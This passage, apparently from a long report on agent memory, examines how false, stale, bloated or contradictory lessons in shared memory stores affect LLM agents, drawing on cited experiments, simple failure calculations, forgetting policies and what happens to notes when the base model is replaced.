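Researchers first studied how such errors build up in agents that stored whole past runs instead of lessons. Xiong, Lin and colleagues (2025), in *How Memory Management Impacts LLM Agents*, tested one agent that answers questions about hospital records, one that plans a car's path and one that identifies network attacks. Most of the tests used GPT-4o-mini, which is long out of date. For each task, the software retrieved similar earlier tasks and showed the agent what it had done. The more a stored task resembled the new one, the more the agent's output resembled the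 stored output, whether or not that output was right. GPT-4o and DeepSeek-V3 had the same tendency. Success rates therefore depended on which runs the software kept:

| What the software added to the store | Hospital records | Driving | Network attacks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing, only the initial examples | 16.9% | 40.5% | 60.3% |
| Every run | 13.0% | 32.5% | 60.0% |
| Runs that a language model approved | 31.4% | 37.0% | 60.7% |
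| Runs that matched the correct answer | 38.9% | 50.9% | 63.3% |

Xiong and colleagues isolated the effect of the errors by giving a second copy of the driving agent the same retrieved tasks, with correct paths in place of the stored ones. The second copy immediately did better. When the software stored every run, or every run that a model approved, the gap between the copies widened over time because each flawed path became an example for later runs. When it stored only accurate runs, the gap closed after about 2,000 tasks.

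The researchers also tried deleting records that tended to lead to poor results. On network attacks, deletion raised accuracy from 63.3% to 67.7% when the software compared results with the correct answers, but lowered it from 60.7% to 53.1% when a language model judged them. A poor judge can therefore do harm both by admitting bad records and by deleting good ones.

Later research suggests that deleting a bad entry may not be enough even when the judge is right. Wang, Panaganti and Zhou (2026), in *More Memory, Worse Agents*, describe a cycle that they call error reproduction:

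false lesson → run → log of the run → new lesson

A false lesson can influence a new one even if the model writing the new lesson never sees it, because the log contains the actions that the false lesson caused. Deleting the false lesson doesn't remove the logs or the later lessons. In the payment example, someone would have to notice separately that the lesson about the slow supplier was also wrong.

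To test whether saved lessons do harm, Wang and colleagues built an agent that looks up similar past runs before a task and often writes itself guidance from them. One version saved this guidance for later tasks, while the other discarded it and kept only the records of the runs. With Llama-4-Scout on AlfWorld's household tasks, the agent succeeded 54.7% of the time when it discarded the guidance and 26.7% when it saved it. An agent with no memory succeeded 29.3% of the time, so saving the guidance cancelled the whole benefit of memory. The loss from saving guidance was 12.3 points on WebShop. With Qwen3-Coder-Next, it was 3.3 points on AlfWorld and 6.7 on WebShop.

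Error reproduction would explain these losses, but so would guidance that suits one task and misleads the agent on the next. For more direct evidence, Wang and colleagues traced which saved lessons the agent had read during the runs that produced each new lesson. In most of six settings, new lessons were more likely to be bad, by as much as 55 percentage points, if the agent had read a bad lesson during those runs. This is weak evidence, because a lesson could count as bad after as few as three runs, and a difficult type of task would make both the old and new lessons look bad. Wang and colleagues present the pattern as an association, not as proof of a cause.

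The paper's main experiment also gives a reason not to abandon saved lessons. Across nine combinations of model and benchmark, agents with saved lessons averaged 49.0%, compared with about 41% for agents without memory, and did better in every combination. Agents that kept only records and wrote fresh guidance averaged 59.9%. All three models were open-weight and well behind the best models of late 2026, and stronger models may be quicker to doubt a note that conflicts with what they see.

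### What a shared store does to the number of failures

A clerk with the wrong cutoff time will pay some suppliers late, while the clerk at the next desk may know better. When agents share a store, all of them can read the wrong time from their next run onward. The extra failures come to:

tasks per day × share of tasks affected × loss of success × days until someone finds the error

Suppose a firm's agents do 2,000 tasks a day. A false lesson affects 3% of these tasks and lowers their success rate by 20 percentage points, and the firm takes ten days to find it. The lesson then causes 2,000 × 0.03 × 0.20 × 10 = 120 extra failures. A worker who does ten tasks a day and has the same false belief for ten days would cause 0.6 extra failures on average.

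A 20-point loss from a mistaken lesson is realistic. In a test by Wang and colleagues on 30 AppWorld tasks, an agent completed 40% with correct procedures, 20% with versions that contained a wrong rule, and 23% with no procedures. Most of the loss was therefore the missing benefit of a correct lesson. Some lessons are worse than none, though, and the block that contained the always-answer rule lowered an agent's score by about 32 points.

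In both calculations, the extra failures amount to 0.6% of all the work. The agents cause 200 times as many only because they do 200 times as much work. The shared store is unusual because it can give all the agents the same mistaken lesson at once, which would rarely happen with 200 clerks.

A high volume of work also makes an error easier to find. If the agents normally succeed 90% of the time, failures on the 60 affected tasks a day would rise from about 6 to about 18, and anyone tracking that type of task would notice on the first day. A manager who watched only the total would see about 212 failures instead of 200, which is within the normal daily variation (a standard deviation of about 13). In that case, ten days is a reasonable guess for how long the error would take to find.

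The clerk would come across only three affected tasks in those ten days and could easily get all of them right. The clerk would need 2,000 working days, or about eight years, to handle the 600 affected tasks that the agents finish in ten. If it takes 600 tasks to expose the error, the clerk will eventually cause the same 120 failures. But many checks happen on a schedule, such as a monthly reconciliation or an annual audit, and agents can cause far more failures between checks.

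### One store or many

The firm could instead give each agent its own store. Suppose the firm has 200 agents that each do ten tasks a day, and any store, shared or separate, has a 5% chance of acquiring the false lesson. As before, the error lasts ten days.

| | One shared store | 200 separate stores |
|---|---|---|
| Expected extra failures | 6 | 6 |
| Usual result | None; 120 in one case out of 20 | Between 2 and 10 |
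| Standard deviation | 26 | 1.8 |
| Chance that no agent has the error | 95% | Less than 0.01% |
| Corrections needed if the error occurs | 1 | About 10, in stores that someone must first identify |

The average harm is the same, but with the shared store it varies about 14 times as much (the square root of 200). Whether this matters depends on the kind of failure. A firm can probably absorb 120 late expense claims, but 120 duplicate payments in two weeks might leave it short of cash, so it would be better off with a few duplicates every time.

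Mistakes are easier to correct in a shared store. Once someone has corrected the cutoff time there, every agent has the right one from its next run, while a firm with 200 clerks would have to send a memo and hope they read it. With separate stores, some agents would almost always have the error, and the firm would have to search for them. Good lessons also spread faster through a shared store, which is the main reason to have one.

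The table assumes that separate stores make their mistakes independently, which is unlikely when all the agents run on the same base model. IBM's agents repeatedly made the same false assumption about page limits. A correlation of only 0.1 between any two stores would raise the standard deviation for the separate stores from 1.8 to about 8.5 and remove much of their advantage.

The averages are equal only if the shared store is also no more likely than a separate one to contain the error. If all 200 agents can write to it freely, and each has a 5% chance of producing the false lesson, at least one almost certainly will. The expected harm would then be close to 120 failures instead of 6. A shared store therefore needs a check on what goes into it, and that check has to be stricter when more agents can write to it.

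### The loss of variety

A shared playbook can also stop agents from discovering that it is wrong. *Exploration and Exploitation in Organizational Learning* (March, 1991) shows how this happens in a simulated organisation with 50 people and a "code", the organisation's official beliefs. Reality consists of 30 facts, each with the value 1 or −1. Each person starts with a random belief or no opinion about each fact, and the code starts with no opinion on any.

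In each period, a person whose belief about a fact differs from the code adopts the code's version with probability p₁. The code learns only from people who are right about more facts than it is. If k more of these people differ from the code than match it about a fact, the code's version changes with probability 1 − (1 − p₂)ᵏ, where p₂ measures how readily the code learns. Nobody observes reality directly. Eventually everyone has the same beliefs, some of which may be false, and those beliefs stop changing.

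Across 80 simulations, organisations ended up knowing more when their members were slow to adopt the code, the organisation's shared set of beliefs. The code can improve only by learning from people who disagree with it, and fast learners soon stop disagreeing. If the code stays the same and members have a 90% chance of adopting each of its beliefs in each period, only 0.1% of dissenting beliefs survive three periods, compared with 73% if the chance is 10%. Organisations did best when the code learned quickly and people learned slowly. A mixture of fast and slow learners also did better than a uniform group with the same average speed. The slow learners contributed most of the variety but the fast ones got most of the benefit, so individuals had little reason to learn slowly.

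The model is a simulation, not a study of real firms, but its logic applies fairly well to agents. A harness that loads one playbook into every run makes p₁ close to 1, since coding agents followed an instruction file in about 90% of their choices even when all the existing code contradicted it. If the playbook tells agents to phone a supplier about every mismatched invoice, no run will reveal that the supplier's website gives the answer faster. Agents that share a base model also start with less variety than the 50 simulated people in March's model.

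Unlike the people in March's model, who lose their old beliefs for good, an agent conforms only while the playbook is in its context. A developer can therefore restore some variety at any time by running a small share of tasks without the playbook. Staff turnover has a similar effect in the model, because newcomers don't yet believe what everyone else does. But turnover also lowers average knowledge, since longer-serving employees know more. Similarly, the runs without the playbook will do worse on average if the playbook is good.

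### Several agents writing at once

A shared store can also lose correct information. Suppose two agents open the same table of contract terms. The first adds a notice period and saves the table. The second, still working from the copy it opened, adds a liability limit and saves its version over the first. The notice period disappears, and neither agent gets an error message. An agent that reads the table later may conclude that the contract has no notice period.

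When several of Anthropic's agents wrote to one table, the legal brief covered only 41 of 57 facts. A rebuild with one page per contract recovered the other 16. According to 机器之心, the original instructions had not told the agents that contract terms were the most important part of the job. The new instructions did, and they also had a single agent write each page and quote the terms word for word.

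The new instructions changed emphasis, layout, authorship and the use of quotations all at once, so nobody can tell how many of the 16 missing facts were lost to overwriting and how many to poor summaries. Lorica concludes that shared memory needs the same attention to ownership, versions and simultaneous updates as a shared database. A database can refuse to save a change if someone else has altered the record since the writer opened it. The writer must then read the new version and try again. This check adds little overhead and prevents changes from being overwritten unnoticed. Giving each page one author is simpler still, but that author's mistakes may last longer because no other agent edits the page.

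### Safeguards and their costs

Ding, Nannapaneni and colleagues (2026), in *Always-On Agents*, classified 435 works related to agents that keep information between sessions. They found more research on accumulating and retrieving that information than on controlling or repairing it. They call validation before storage "the missing gate" and rollback (returning to an earlier state) "the rarest capability".

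As a precaution, a firm can keep new notes private at first. In the hybrid arrangement that Wu and colleagues describe, each agent keeps the records of its own tasks, and the team shares only the procedures drawn from them. A false note about a single episode then stays with one agent, although a false procedure still reaches everyone. The firm could also try each new procedure on a tenth of its runs before sharing it with the rest. In the earlier example, a ten-day trial would limit the damage from the false lesson to 12 failures instead of 120, and the other runs would provide a comparison. But if the lesson were good enough to raise the success rate by 20 percentage points, the firm would miss 108 successes while it waited.

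The firm might instead share a lesson only after several agents have proposed it, but this works poorly for common errors. If 5% of 200 agents make the same mistake, about ten will propose the same false lesson, enough to meet a requirement of two or three. The requirement would also exclude rare but useful lessons, such as the one-off guidelines that seemed to account for much of the benefit in IBM's tests.

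Approval by a person or a stronger model also takes time. Suppose a good lesson raises the success rate by 20 percentage points on 60 tasks a day, so each day of waiting means 12 fewer successes, while a bad lesson causes 120 failures before anyone finds it. If review takes one day and catches every bad lesson, it prevents as many failures as it causes when one proposal in eleven is bad, not counting the reviewers' time. Staff at Nori reject most of their agents' proposals, so review is probably worthwhile there even if many of the rejected proposals were harmless.

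A model can review lessons more cheaply, with mixed results. When Wang and colleagues had GPT-5.5 screen new lessons on WebShop, the success rate of an agent that used saved lessons rose from 38.7% to 46.0%. But when they gave the approved lessons to the agent that otherwise wrote fresh guidance for each task from its own records, its success rate fell from 56.0% to 44.0%. Approved lessons can still be worse than the guidance the agent would have written itself.

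A lesson's provenance is a record of where it came from and which runs have read it. This record helps reviewers judge the lesson, and it matters even more after an error, because it shows which later lessons and finished tasks to check. If the harness retrieves a lesson only for relevant tasks, the firm in the example has to check 600 tasks. If the harness loads the whole playbook every time, as ACE does, all 20,000 runs have read the false lesson, and every lesson written since then might derive from it. Provenance also helps when an outsider has planted a false memory, which may not affect an agent's work until long after the session that introduced it.

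Version history lets the firm restore the playbook from before the error. Instruction files in a code repository already have a version history. The Decoder's *Claude's new "Dreaming" feature is designed to let AI agents learn* reports that Anthropic's dreaming feature builds a new memory from the existing one and up to 100 past sessions and leaves the original intact, so the firm can go back to that too. But restoring a ten-day-old version also discards every good lesson learned since then, unless someone adds them back. The false lesson may also return at the next consolidation if the logs still contain runs that followed it.

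Rolling back the memory store doesn't undo what the agents have already done. They will send the next payment before the right cutoff, but someone at the firm still has to ask a supplier to return last week's duplicate payment.

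## Stale, bloated and contradictory notes, and rules for forgetting

The fifth premise is that lessons stay valid as the firm and the model change. Every workplace changes too much for that to be true of every lesson, and a lesson that was right when an agent wrote it can be wrong six months later. The argument therefore needs a weaker version of the premise, in which developers can remove outdated notes without losing too many good ones. A new model can also make notes out of date, but changes in the workplace are enough to test the premise.

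Suppose a team uses agents to maintain an online shop's software. In March, an agent notes that the payment service takes amounts in pence. In June, the team switches to a new version that takes pounds, which makes the note stale. An agent that follows the note sends "4250" for an order of £42.50, and the service charges the customer £4,250.

A store is bloated when it holds so much text that useful notes are hard to find or take a lot of compute to read. The shop's store might contain 300 accurate descriptions of bugs that the team fixed long ago.

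Two notes contradict each other when they call for different actions in the same situation. For example, an agent may have one note to save dates in universal time and another to save them in local time. One of them may be stale, but both could be right if the first came from the billing code and the second from the sales-report code. Deleting the billing note because it is older would then break the billing.

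These problems need different remedies. Someone has to check the notes against the payment service to find the stale one, because it may not conflict with any other note. Fixing bloat means removing true notes, or at least keeping them out of the context. Resolving the contradiction means finding out which note is current or where each one applies. A team that treated all three problems as bloat and deleted the notes its agents seldom read would keep the stale note about pence, because agents read it every time they work on payments.

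A stale note gives no sign that it is out of date. *When Stale Constraints Go Unchecked* (2026) points out that the note still links correctly to its original source, and its stored text is the same whether or not a newer record exists. In *The State of Agent Memory* (2026), Bronsdon writes that two weeks after he gave his own agent a lasting memory, it reported that a supplier's approval was still pending, although he had cleared it a week earlier.

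### What outdated notes cost

Zhou, Ouyang and colleagues (2026), in *TEPA*, tested whether outdated notes can be worse than none. A simulated agent chose a tool for each of 160 tasks. At first, the tool that worked for each type of task stayed the same. Minor changes followed, and then a full reversal, in which the tasks looked the same as before but a different tool worked. The agent had to discover this from its results. The researchers repeated the series with 50 random seeds and compared several kinds of memory, including an append-only memory, which adds notes but never withdraws them.

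| Memory | Success during the full reversal |
|---|---|
| Append-only | 0.210 |
| Latest successful method replaces the old one | 0.210 |
| None | 0.309 |
| Clears everything after a failure | 0.796 |
| Withdraws only the contradicted note | 0.950 |

Replacing old notes with new ones did not help here because the software saved only successful methods. The agent kept choosing the old tool, so the software never had a successful use of the new one to save.

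The scores cover only the reversal. Append-only memory did well while conditions were stable, and over all 160 tasks it trailed the best method by 16.7 percentage points. The agent was also a fixed program, whereas a language model might have noticed the failures and tried something else. A second version of the test used real data files and gave almost the same scores (0.203 with append-only memory and 0.298 with none), but a fixed program made the choices there too. The experiment therefore shows how much outdated notes harm an agent that follows them, but not how often a language model would follow them.

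Other studies suggest that language models often rely on outdated information. In *GLOVE* (2026), an agent running on GPT-4o, now an old model, completed 85% of its tasks in a simulated shop. After the meaning of some terms in the shop changed, it completed none. *When Retrieval Is Not Enough* (2026) compares prompts of equal length with and without obsolete facts. The small model Qwen2.5 answered all 74 questions correctly without the obsolete facts, but only 33 with them. The newer Qwen3 was affected less, dropping from 74 to 65.

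Retrieving more text can reduce accuracy. In the same study, Qwen2.5 answered 69 of 100 questions correctly with a small retrieval budget and 58 with one eight times as large, because the larger budget let in more outdated facts. Errors also occur when retrieval is perfect. *Can Agent Memory Systems Track Evolving State?* (2026) reports that DeepSeek-V4-Flash got 36 of 306 questions wrong even though it always had the evidence it needed. Judges from two model families agreed that 16 of these errors came from using outdated information, though human reviewers tended to attribute fewer errors to this cause.

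Zhou and colleagues give a condition for when a store does more harm than good. Let ξ be the chance that the agent sees an outdated note, η the chance that it follows the note, and b the benefit of the notes that are still true. The agent is better off with no memory if

ξη > b

If 30% of tasks bring up an outdated note and the agent follows it 90% of the time, outdated notes lower its success rate by 27 percentage points. The other notes would have to raise it by more than that to justify keeping the store as it is.

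Withdrawing bad notes does not guarantee a benefit either. In a test with users whose preferences changed, append-only memory scored 0.138 during the reversal, compared with 0.837 for no memory. The most careful version of Zhou and colleagues' method avoided this harm, but its score of 0.910 over the whole series was statistically indistinguishable from the score with no memory.

### Two sets of notes from one video game

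Anthropic's experiments with *Pokémon Red* show how bloated notes can hold an agent back. After about 10,000 steps, Claude Sonnet 3.7 had one badge and 413 files, while Claude Fable 5, a far stronger model, had four badges and about ten files. 机器之心 reports that the older model had spread its files over 225 folders, while the newer one used two. The Ukrainian site InternetUA puts the older model's notes at about 978,000 characters and the newer one's at about 43,400. At four characters per token, that is roughly 245,000 tokens against 11,000.

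Sonnet 3.7 also spent more and more of its time on its notes. Around step 10,000, it began its fourth set of "main" folders. Over the next 17 steps, it created six files, deleted nine and made no move in the game.

The game shows the player's money and position on every turn, so Fable 5 left them out of its notes and wrote down only what it would otherwise lose. Claude Opus 5.5 kept a similarly small set of notes and finished the game.

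Even tidy notes can contain doubtful advice. After Fable 5 failed seven times to catch one of the easiest creatures in the game, it wrote that it should change the rhythm of its button presses after three failures in a row, and that this had worked at once. Catching a creature depends partly on chance, so this may be the superstitious learning that Levitt and March describe.

Fable 5 tends to leave out of its notes what it can see, which would suit the online shop. An agent can look up which version of the payment service the code uses, and a fact it looks up each time can't go stale in its notes. But it can find the team's reason for rejecting another service only if somebody wrote it down.

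A large store also makes good notes harder to find. Lorica describes an agent framework that saved a rule for every recurring puzzle but picked only six entries before each task. When a puzzle came back and the right rule was available, the framework picked it only 40 of 154 times.

### Policies for forgetting

Ding and colleagues found that only 66 of the 435 works in their survey dealt with forgetting. The available policies go wrong in different ways, and several would delete the note a team most needs.

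The simplest rule for forgetting is an expiry date. If every note lasts 90 days, the software deletes many that are still true. And if the note about pence goes out of date on day 30, the software keeps it for another two months. Separate expiry dates for different kinds of fact would be better, but someone has to sort the facts. In *Ground Truth First* (2026), an automatic system that sorted facts by how long they were likely to last put 120 of 161 in the expected class.

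Decay lowers a note's priority as it ages or goes unused. *Governing Evolving Memory in LLM Agents* (2026) describes a version based on the Weibull curve, which engineers use to model how long parts last:

w(t) = exp(−(t/η)^κ)

Here w is the note's weight, t is the time since the software last successfully retrieved it, η sets the speed of decay (this is not the η in the previous formula), and κ sets the shape of the curve. With η at 90 days and κ at 1, an unused note keeps 33% of its weight after 100 days and 2% after a year. Developers choose a threshold for deletion. *MemArchitect* (2026), which uses a different curve, compresses notes about events when their score is between 0.3 and 0.7 and deletes those below 0.3. With the Weibull settings above, an unused note would reach 0.3 after 108 days.

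This policy works poorly for safety lessons that are rarely needed. Suppose an agent once corrupted the shop's database by restoring a backup while another program was still writing to the database. The lesson is to stop that program first. If the team restores a backup about once every two years, the software will have deleted the lesson about 20 months before anyone needs it. An engineer who had lived through the accident would almost certainly remember it. The stale note about pence survives because agents retrieve it every week, and each retrieval restarts the countdown to deletion.

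Tests of decay are not encouraging. *Toward Efficient Agents* (2026), a survey, reports that forgetting curves kept stores small and retrieval fast in one set of experiments but substantially reduced performance. In *GLOVE*, an agent whose memory included such a curve still completed only 20% of its shopping tasks after the change of terms; the curve did not account for whether a note was true.

Replacing old notes with newer ones deals with staleness more directly. The software compares each new note with the old ones and retires any that the new one contradicts. In *TASK Memory* (2026), the software stored 100 facts and later revised 50 of them. Qwen3-8B gave the current value for 33.3% of the revised facts when both versions were kept, 79.3% when it decided which notes to retire, and 86.0% when every outdated note was correctly replaced.

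The hard part is deciding which notes concern the same thing. A cruder rule in *TASK Memory* compared only the addresses the software had given the notes, without using the model. It wrongly retired 47% of the notes in a collection on one subject. In an example of the same mistake from *Ground Truth First*, the software had filed a permanent allergy under the user's current state of health. When the user caught a cold, a note about the cold replaced the one about the allergy. Replacement can also keep too much, because it happens only when somebody writes a newer note. If no agent records the June switch to pounds, the old note stays.

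Developers cannot assume that a memory product replaces old notes. *StaleBench* (2026) examines two releases of one software library and finds that the later one no longer compared new facts with old ones by default, although the documented interface had not changed. A simple wrapper containing no language model improved the two releases by 18.0 and 36.7 points. Better models alone may not solve the problem. *Supersede* (2026) reports that neither a larger model nor a larger memory closed the gap in handling changed facts, but training a small model to keep its notes current nearly doubled its accuracy.

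Rechecking a note when its source changes suits the payment example best. If the note names the payment service's documentation as its source, a new version of that documentation can trigger a check, even if no agent has made a mistake yet. In *GLOVE*, agents that verified their notes against the environment recovered to about 90% success after the change of terms.

This policy fails when the source is out of date, or when the note came from something software can't watch, such as a remark in a meeting. Checking also takes time, so a team with thousands of notes will check only some. *When Stale Constraints Go Unchecked* examines this problem by giving an agent a limited number of requests and a note based on a record from day 31. A newer record replaced the old one on day 68, and the agent had to decide on day 79 what to do. One request was enough to find the correction, so the agent could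 miss it only by using its requests on other notes. Software that deletes a note as soon as its source changes, without rereading the source, will also delete true notes whenever somebody reformats a page.

Deletion by measured usefulness removes notes that do not seem to improve results. Zhou and colleagues' method is of this type. It counts how often later evidence supported a note (s) and contradicted it (f), and estimates the note's reliability as

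(s + 1) / (s + f + 2)

This avoids a flaw in Wu and colleagues' formula, since one success in one attempt now scores 0.67 and fifty in fifty scores 0.98. But a note with fifty successes would need 119 contradictions before its score fell below the cutoff of 0.3. Zhou and colleagues therefore also withdraw a note if its recent success rate is below 0.34, once there are at least three outcomes.

Three outcomes were enough in their simulation because a tool either worked or didn't. In an office, a method that works 80% of the time has about a 10% chance of failing at least twice in three attempts, and the rule would then withdraw a good note. Rarely needed lessons produce too few outcomes to judge. If agents need the backup lesson once in two years, a developer who wanted twenty outcomes would wait forty years, and until then the lesson would look useless.

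Periodic consolidation can combine the other policies by having a model reread the store and the logs between runs. It corrected Claude's false note about the building near Mount Moon, which had been wrong from the start, and the log showed where the building was. But if the payment service changes on Monday and no agent uses it until Friday, the logs that a model reads on Wednesday won't show the change. Consolidation may also drop lessons that came up only once, and such lessons seemed to account for much of the benefit in IBM's tests.

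All these policies do less damage if people can undo their effects. *When Should LLM Agents Forget?* (2026) recommends that keeping and deleting notes be auditable and reversible where possible. *MoM* (2026) points out that a system cannot recover a fact it has overwritten if the replacement was wrong, and proposes recording the conflict as unresolved instead of forcing a choice. That would suit the two notes about dates. In *What Should an Agent Forget?* (2026), the software stops treating a replaced fact as active but keeps it in the history with a link to its replacement.

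The archive has to stay out of the agent's ordinary context. *Ground Truth First* reports that showing replaced facts to the model brought outdated values back into its answers. Information that a team must erase, such as a customer's personal details, does not belong in an archive. Ding and colleagues warn that deleting a record often leaves copies in summaries the software made earlier.

### A rule for keeping or deleting a note

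A team can compare notes by estimating what each one is worth per run:

V = u × [qB − (1 − q)H] − c

Here u is the chance that a run uses the note, q is the chance that the note is still true, B is the benefit if it is true, H is the harm if it is false, and c is the cost of reading it. The team keeps the note if V is positive. Zhou and colleagues make roughly the same comparison for a whole store of notes.

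Suppose the shop's agents do ten runs a day and the harness loads every note into every run, at £0.001 per note. The figures in this example are invented.

| Note | u | q | B | H | V per run |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| How to run the tests | 0.3 | 0.95 | £0.20 | £0.20 | +£0.053 |
| The payment service expects pence | 0.02 | 0.8 | £5 | £200 | −£0.721 |
| Stop other programs before restoring a backup | 0.0002 | 0.9 | £20,000 | £100 | +£3.597 |
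| Details of an old bug | 0.0005 | 0.7 | £1 | £1 | −£0.0008 |

The backup lesson is worth the most, although agents use it only once in 5,000 runs. The note about pence does the most harm, even though it is probably still true. Deleting it would raise its value from negative to zero, but checking it is better. If confirmed, the note would be worth about £0.10 a run, or £99 over the next thousand runs. If a check costs £2 and has an 80% chance of confirming the note, it is worth roughly £77 after its cost.

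The rule also gives each note its own expiry date. V is zero when

q = (H + c/u) / (B + H)

The note about pence is worth keeping only while it has at least a 97.6% chance of being true. If payment services of this kind change once every two years on average, the chance falls to that level in about 18 days. The backup lesson is worth keeping until its chance of being true falls below 0.5%, which would take more than ten years at the same rate of change. A single expiry date for the whole store would therefore be far too late for the first note or far too early for the second.

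The note about the old bug costs less than a tenth of a penny per run, so deleting it alone would save little. Three hundred such notes would cost about 24 pence per run and might also distract the model. Moving them to files the agent can search would save most of that money and keep the notes. The backup lesson should stay where the agent will see it, because an agent about to restore a backup may not search for warnings.

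The inputs are hard to estimate. Retrieval logs give a fair estimate of u, and a project's history shows how often things change. But B and H for rare events are guesses, and a guess of £200 instead of £20,000 would cut the value of the backup lesson to about three and a half pence per run. The rule would still keep the lesson, which suggests that rough estimates are often good enough. The rule also treats notes as independent, so it would undervalue two notes that are useful only together.

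### How organisations forget

Manufacturers have the opposite trouble, because they lose knowledge that they would like to keep. Economists describe this with a knowledge-depreciation equation:

Kₜ = λKₜ₋₁ + Qₜ

K is the firm's stock of production experience in month t, Q is that month's output, and λ is the share of earlier experience that survives from one month to the next. The hours needed to build each unit fall as K rises. The traditional learning curve assumes λ is 1, which means the firm never loses any experience.

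Linda Argote, Sara Beckman and Dennis Epple tested this assumption in 1990 with records of Liberty ships, the cargo ships that American yards mass-produced during the Second World War. They estimated λ at about 0.75 a month, a rate at which only 3% of a yard's experience would survive for a year. A yard with steady output could never accumulate more experience than four months' production would give it, because K levels off at Q / (1 − λ).

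C. Lanier Benkard found slower forgetting in his 2000 study of Lockheed's L-1011 TriStar airliner. He estimated that about 4% of experience was lost each month, which leaves 61% of the experience after a year. He also found that experience with one version of the aircraft carried over only partly to the next. Peter Thompson returned to the Liberty ships in 2007 with better data and estimated a monthly loss of roughly 4–6%, far below the earlier figure of 25%. The two lower estimates are fairly close, so the claim that organisations forget nearly everything within a year now looks doubtful.

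A memory store has an advantage over a shipyard because it does not lose text when production slows or a worker leaves. But a file has no protection against going stale, which is closer to what Benkard found with different versions of the aircraft. If 3% of a project's notes become false each month and nobody removes them, 31% of the original notes will be false after a year, and the harness will keep loading them. Instead of having to work out a forgotten technique again, as a shipyard would, an agent with a stale note may carry out the wrong one.

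Long-serving employees forget things too, but they keep up with changes without much effort. An engineer at the shop would probably hear about the switch to pounds in a meeting or from a colleague over lunch, and would never again knowingly send an amount in pence. Keeping an agent's notes current takes a deliberate process. The team could have every change to the payment service trigger a check of the notes that depend on it, if somebody had recorded which notes those were.

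## What happens to the notes when the model is replaced

A clerk who retires after twenty years takes along most of what they knew about the firm, but when a company replaces an agent's base model, the memory store remains and the new model reads notes it didn't write. Goyal and Ray (2026), in *Does Your Agent's Memory Survive a Model Upgrade?*, point out that a store may build up over months or years while the models around it change much sooner. The premise that lessons stay valid therefore has to hold when the model changes as well as when the workplace does.

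It is unclear whether a new model that inherits the notes has the equivalent of years on the job or is more like a new employee reading a predecessor's notes. In one way, replacing the model matters less than replacing an employee, because the old model had no memory of the job beyond the notes either. But the old model was reading notes by a writer with exactly its own habits. A reminder it wrote for itself may be too vague for the new model, and some of its warnings may be about mistakes the new model would never make.

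### Which notes survive

The examples in this table are invented, apart from the HEIC receipts and the rule about failures.

| Kind of note | Example | Likely effect on a new model |
|---|---|---|
| Fact about the workplace | The claims procedure does not support HEIC receipts | Still true, and usually still useful |
| Workaround for a weakness of the old model | Start a fresh session before the context is half full | Wastes effort, and may hold the new model back |
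| Wording that suited the old model | "Check the list properly", which the old model took to mean every page | The new model may check only the first page |
| Rule about what to record | Save only failures | The new model may lose lessons it would have saved |

Replacing the model does not make facts about the workplace false, because the claims system works the same way whichever model sends the claim. The facts can still go out of date for other reasons. At worst, the new model would have converted the receipt without the note, and reading the note uses a few extra tokens.

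Many notes combine a fact about the work with a precaution against the model's mistakes. In "The payments app returns five items per page, so always count the items twice," the first half is a fact about the app and the second is a precaution for a model that miscounts. A team that deletes the whole note because the new model counts well will also lose the fact about page size.

### Workarounds that a newer model did not need

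Anthropic's *Harness design for long-running application development* (2026) describes a workaround that a newer model soon made unnecessary. The harness had Claude build complete web applications over several hours. Claude Sonnet 4.5 tended to wrap up its work early as it approached what it treated as its context limit. Summarising the conversation did not fix this, so the harness cleared the context entirely and started a fresh agent with a written handover. Claude Opus 4.5 mostly did not wrap up early, so the engineer removed the resets.

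The harness for Opus 4.5 still made Claude build one feature at a time, and a separate evaluator agent tested each piece of work. When Opus 4.6 came out, the engineer removed the feature-by-feature structure, and Claude then built a music program, working coherently for more than two hours. The engineer also moved the evaluator to the end of the build. It was worth using only on work at the limit of what the model could do alone, and Opus 4.6 could do more alone. A planner agent, which turned a short request into a full specification, remained useful with both models because Claude built applications with fewer features without it.

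These are one engineer's observations from a few builds, with no scores comparing the harness with and without each part, and they concern software rather than notes. But the resets could just as easily have been a line in a playbook. An engineer who maintains a harness has some reason to check each part, but one line among two hundred might never be checked. An agent on Opus 4.5 would then keep restarting, using tokens on each handover and losing whatever the handover left out.

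### Instructions about memory

Rules about how to use memory can become outdated in the same way. Anthropic tested several on the database questions from Continual Learning Bench. According to 机器之心, it first told Claude only that a memory folder was available, and with just that instruction, Opus 4.7 and Opus 5 clearly benefited from memory. It then tested specific rules one at a time, comparing how much memory helped with and without each.

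The older Sonnet 4.6 did far better with detailed instructions to read its notes and test its guesses, although it is unclear which of the two helped more. Lorica reports that it scored 0.641 with these instructions. *에이전트 메모리, 많이 저장하기보다 검증하고 다시 정리하기 (feat. Anthropic)* reports that Sonnet 5.5 scored 0.644 without any memory. On this task, switching to the newer model improved the score about as much as keeping the old one and giving it those instructions.

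The rule to record only failures probably hurt Opus 4.7 and Opus 5 because a model that follows it strictly cannot save what a column means after answering a question correctly. Without the rule, Opus 5 also saved the answers to earlier questions.

The gain and the loss suggest that it's risky to carry memory instructions over from one model to the next without testing them. They came from different rules, though, so they don't show that the same rule helped an old model and harmed a new one. Anthropic now tells its frontier models only to write a note when someone asks for one or when something is clearly worth keeping.

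### One model reading another's notes

Few experiments have had one model read lessons that another wrote, and most of these swapped notes between rival companies' models instead of passing them from an old model to its successor. In Anthropic's database test, each model wrote its own notes, so the test does not show how Opus 5.5 would have handled Sonnet 4.6's unverified guesses.

*Learning on the Job* (Tablan, Taylor and Bernhem, 2026) reports the most direct test. The agents served simulated bank customers and could search about 700 policy documents. After a failed task, the agent received the correct sequence of actions and wrote a rule for next time. Mistral Large, an open-weight model, and the stronger Claude Sonnet 5 each built a store of these rules over four attempts at 97 tasks. The researchers then froze both stores and had each model try the tasks with the other's notes.

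In *Memory Transfer Learning*, Kim, Kang and colleagues (2026) similarly swapped notes between coding agents. The notes came from other kinds of programming task. The table gives success rates from both studies. For the bank tasks, "own notes" refers to the fourth attempt, when the model had the most notes stored.

| Study | Reader | No notes | Own notes | Another model's notes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
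| Tablan and colleagues | Mistral Large | 6.4% | 23.7% | 28.9% (Claude Sonnet 5) |
| Tablan and colleagues | Claude Sonnet 5 | 24.8% | 49.5% | 31.4% (Mistral Large) |
| Kim and colleagues | GPT-5-mini | 51.5% | 54.3% | 51.8% (DeepSeek V3.2), 52.8% (Qwen3-Coder) |
| Kim and colleagues | DeepSeek V3.2 | 48.6% | 51.1% | 50.1% (GPT-5-mini) |
| Kim and colleagues | Qwen3-Coder | 40.2% | 41.3% | 41.3% (GPT-5-mini) |

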